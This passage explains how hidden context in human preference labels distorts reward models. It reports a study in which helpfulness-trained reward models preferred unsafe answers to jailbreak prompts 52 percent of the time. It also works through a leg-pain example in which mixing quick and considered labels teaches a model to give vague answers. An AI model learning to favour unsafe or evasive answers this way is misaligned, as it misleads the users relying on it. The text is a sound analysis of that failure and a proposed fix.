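Their experiment used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the unsafe answer higher 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 percent for one trained on both.

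The same theorem applies if a developer mixes quick and considered labels without recording which is which. Suppose raters choose B in 30 percent of quick judgments and 80 percent of considered ones. If the dataset has 10,000 quick labels and 500 considered ones, 32 percent of all labels favor B, barely more than with the quick labels alone. The developer would need at least 6,667 considered labels for B to win a majority. If each considered label costs 20 times as much as a quick one, these would cost over 13 times as much as all the quick labels.

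With three answers, mixing quick and considered judgments can produce a winner that neither kind ranks first. Suppose the third answer, D, is a vague reply saying that leg pain has many causes and the user should keep an eye on it. In quick judgments, A beats D 60 percent of the time, D beats B 80 percent, and A beats B 90 percent. In considered judgments, the percentages are the same but with A and B swapped.

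| Average share of comparisons won | Quick labels | Considered labels | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which reassures | 75% | 15% | 45% |
| B, which mentions a clot | 15% | 75% | 45% |
| D, which is vague | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The developer wanted the considered labels to make the model more accurate, but a model trained on the mixture would learn to be vague.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. In their experiment, the text of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent for the two sets combined. A developer could make the same comparison with quick and considered labels, and a similar drop would suggest that the two sets conflict.

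The researchers also tried choosing answers by the low end of the range, which penalizes answers whose scores vary a lot. One version of their model then preferred the unsafe answer only 13 percent of the time and still recognized helpful answers almost as well. This would not help with the calf, because the scores of A and B vary most, so D would win again. The developer should instead record how each label was collected and give the reward model that information. The model can then score answers by quick judgments or by considered ones, and the developer has to choose which score to train on.
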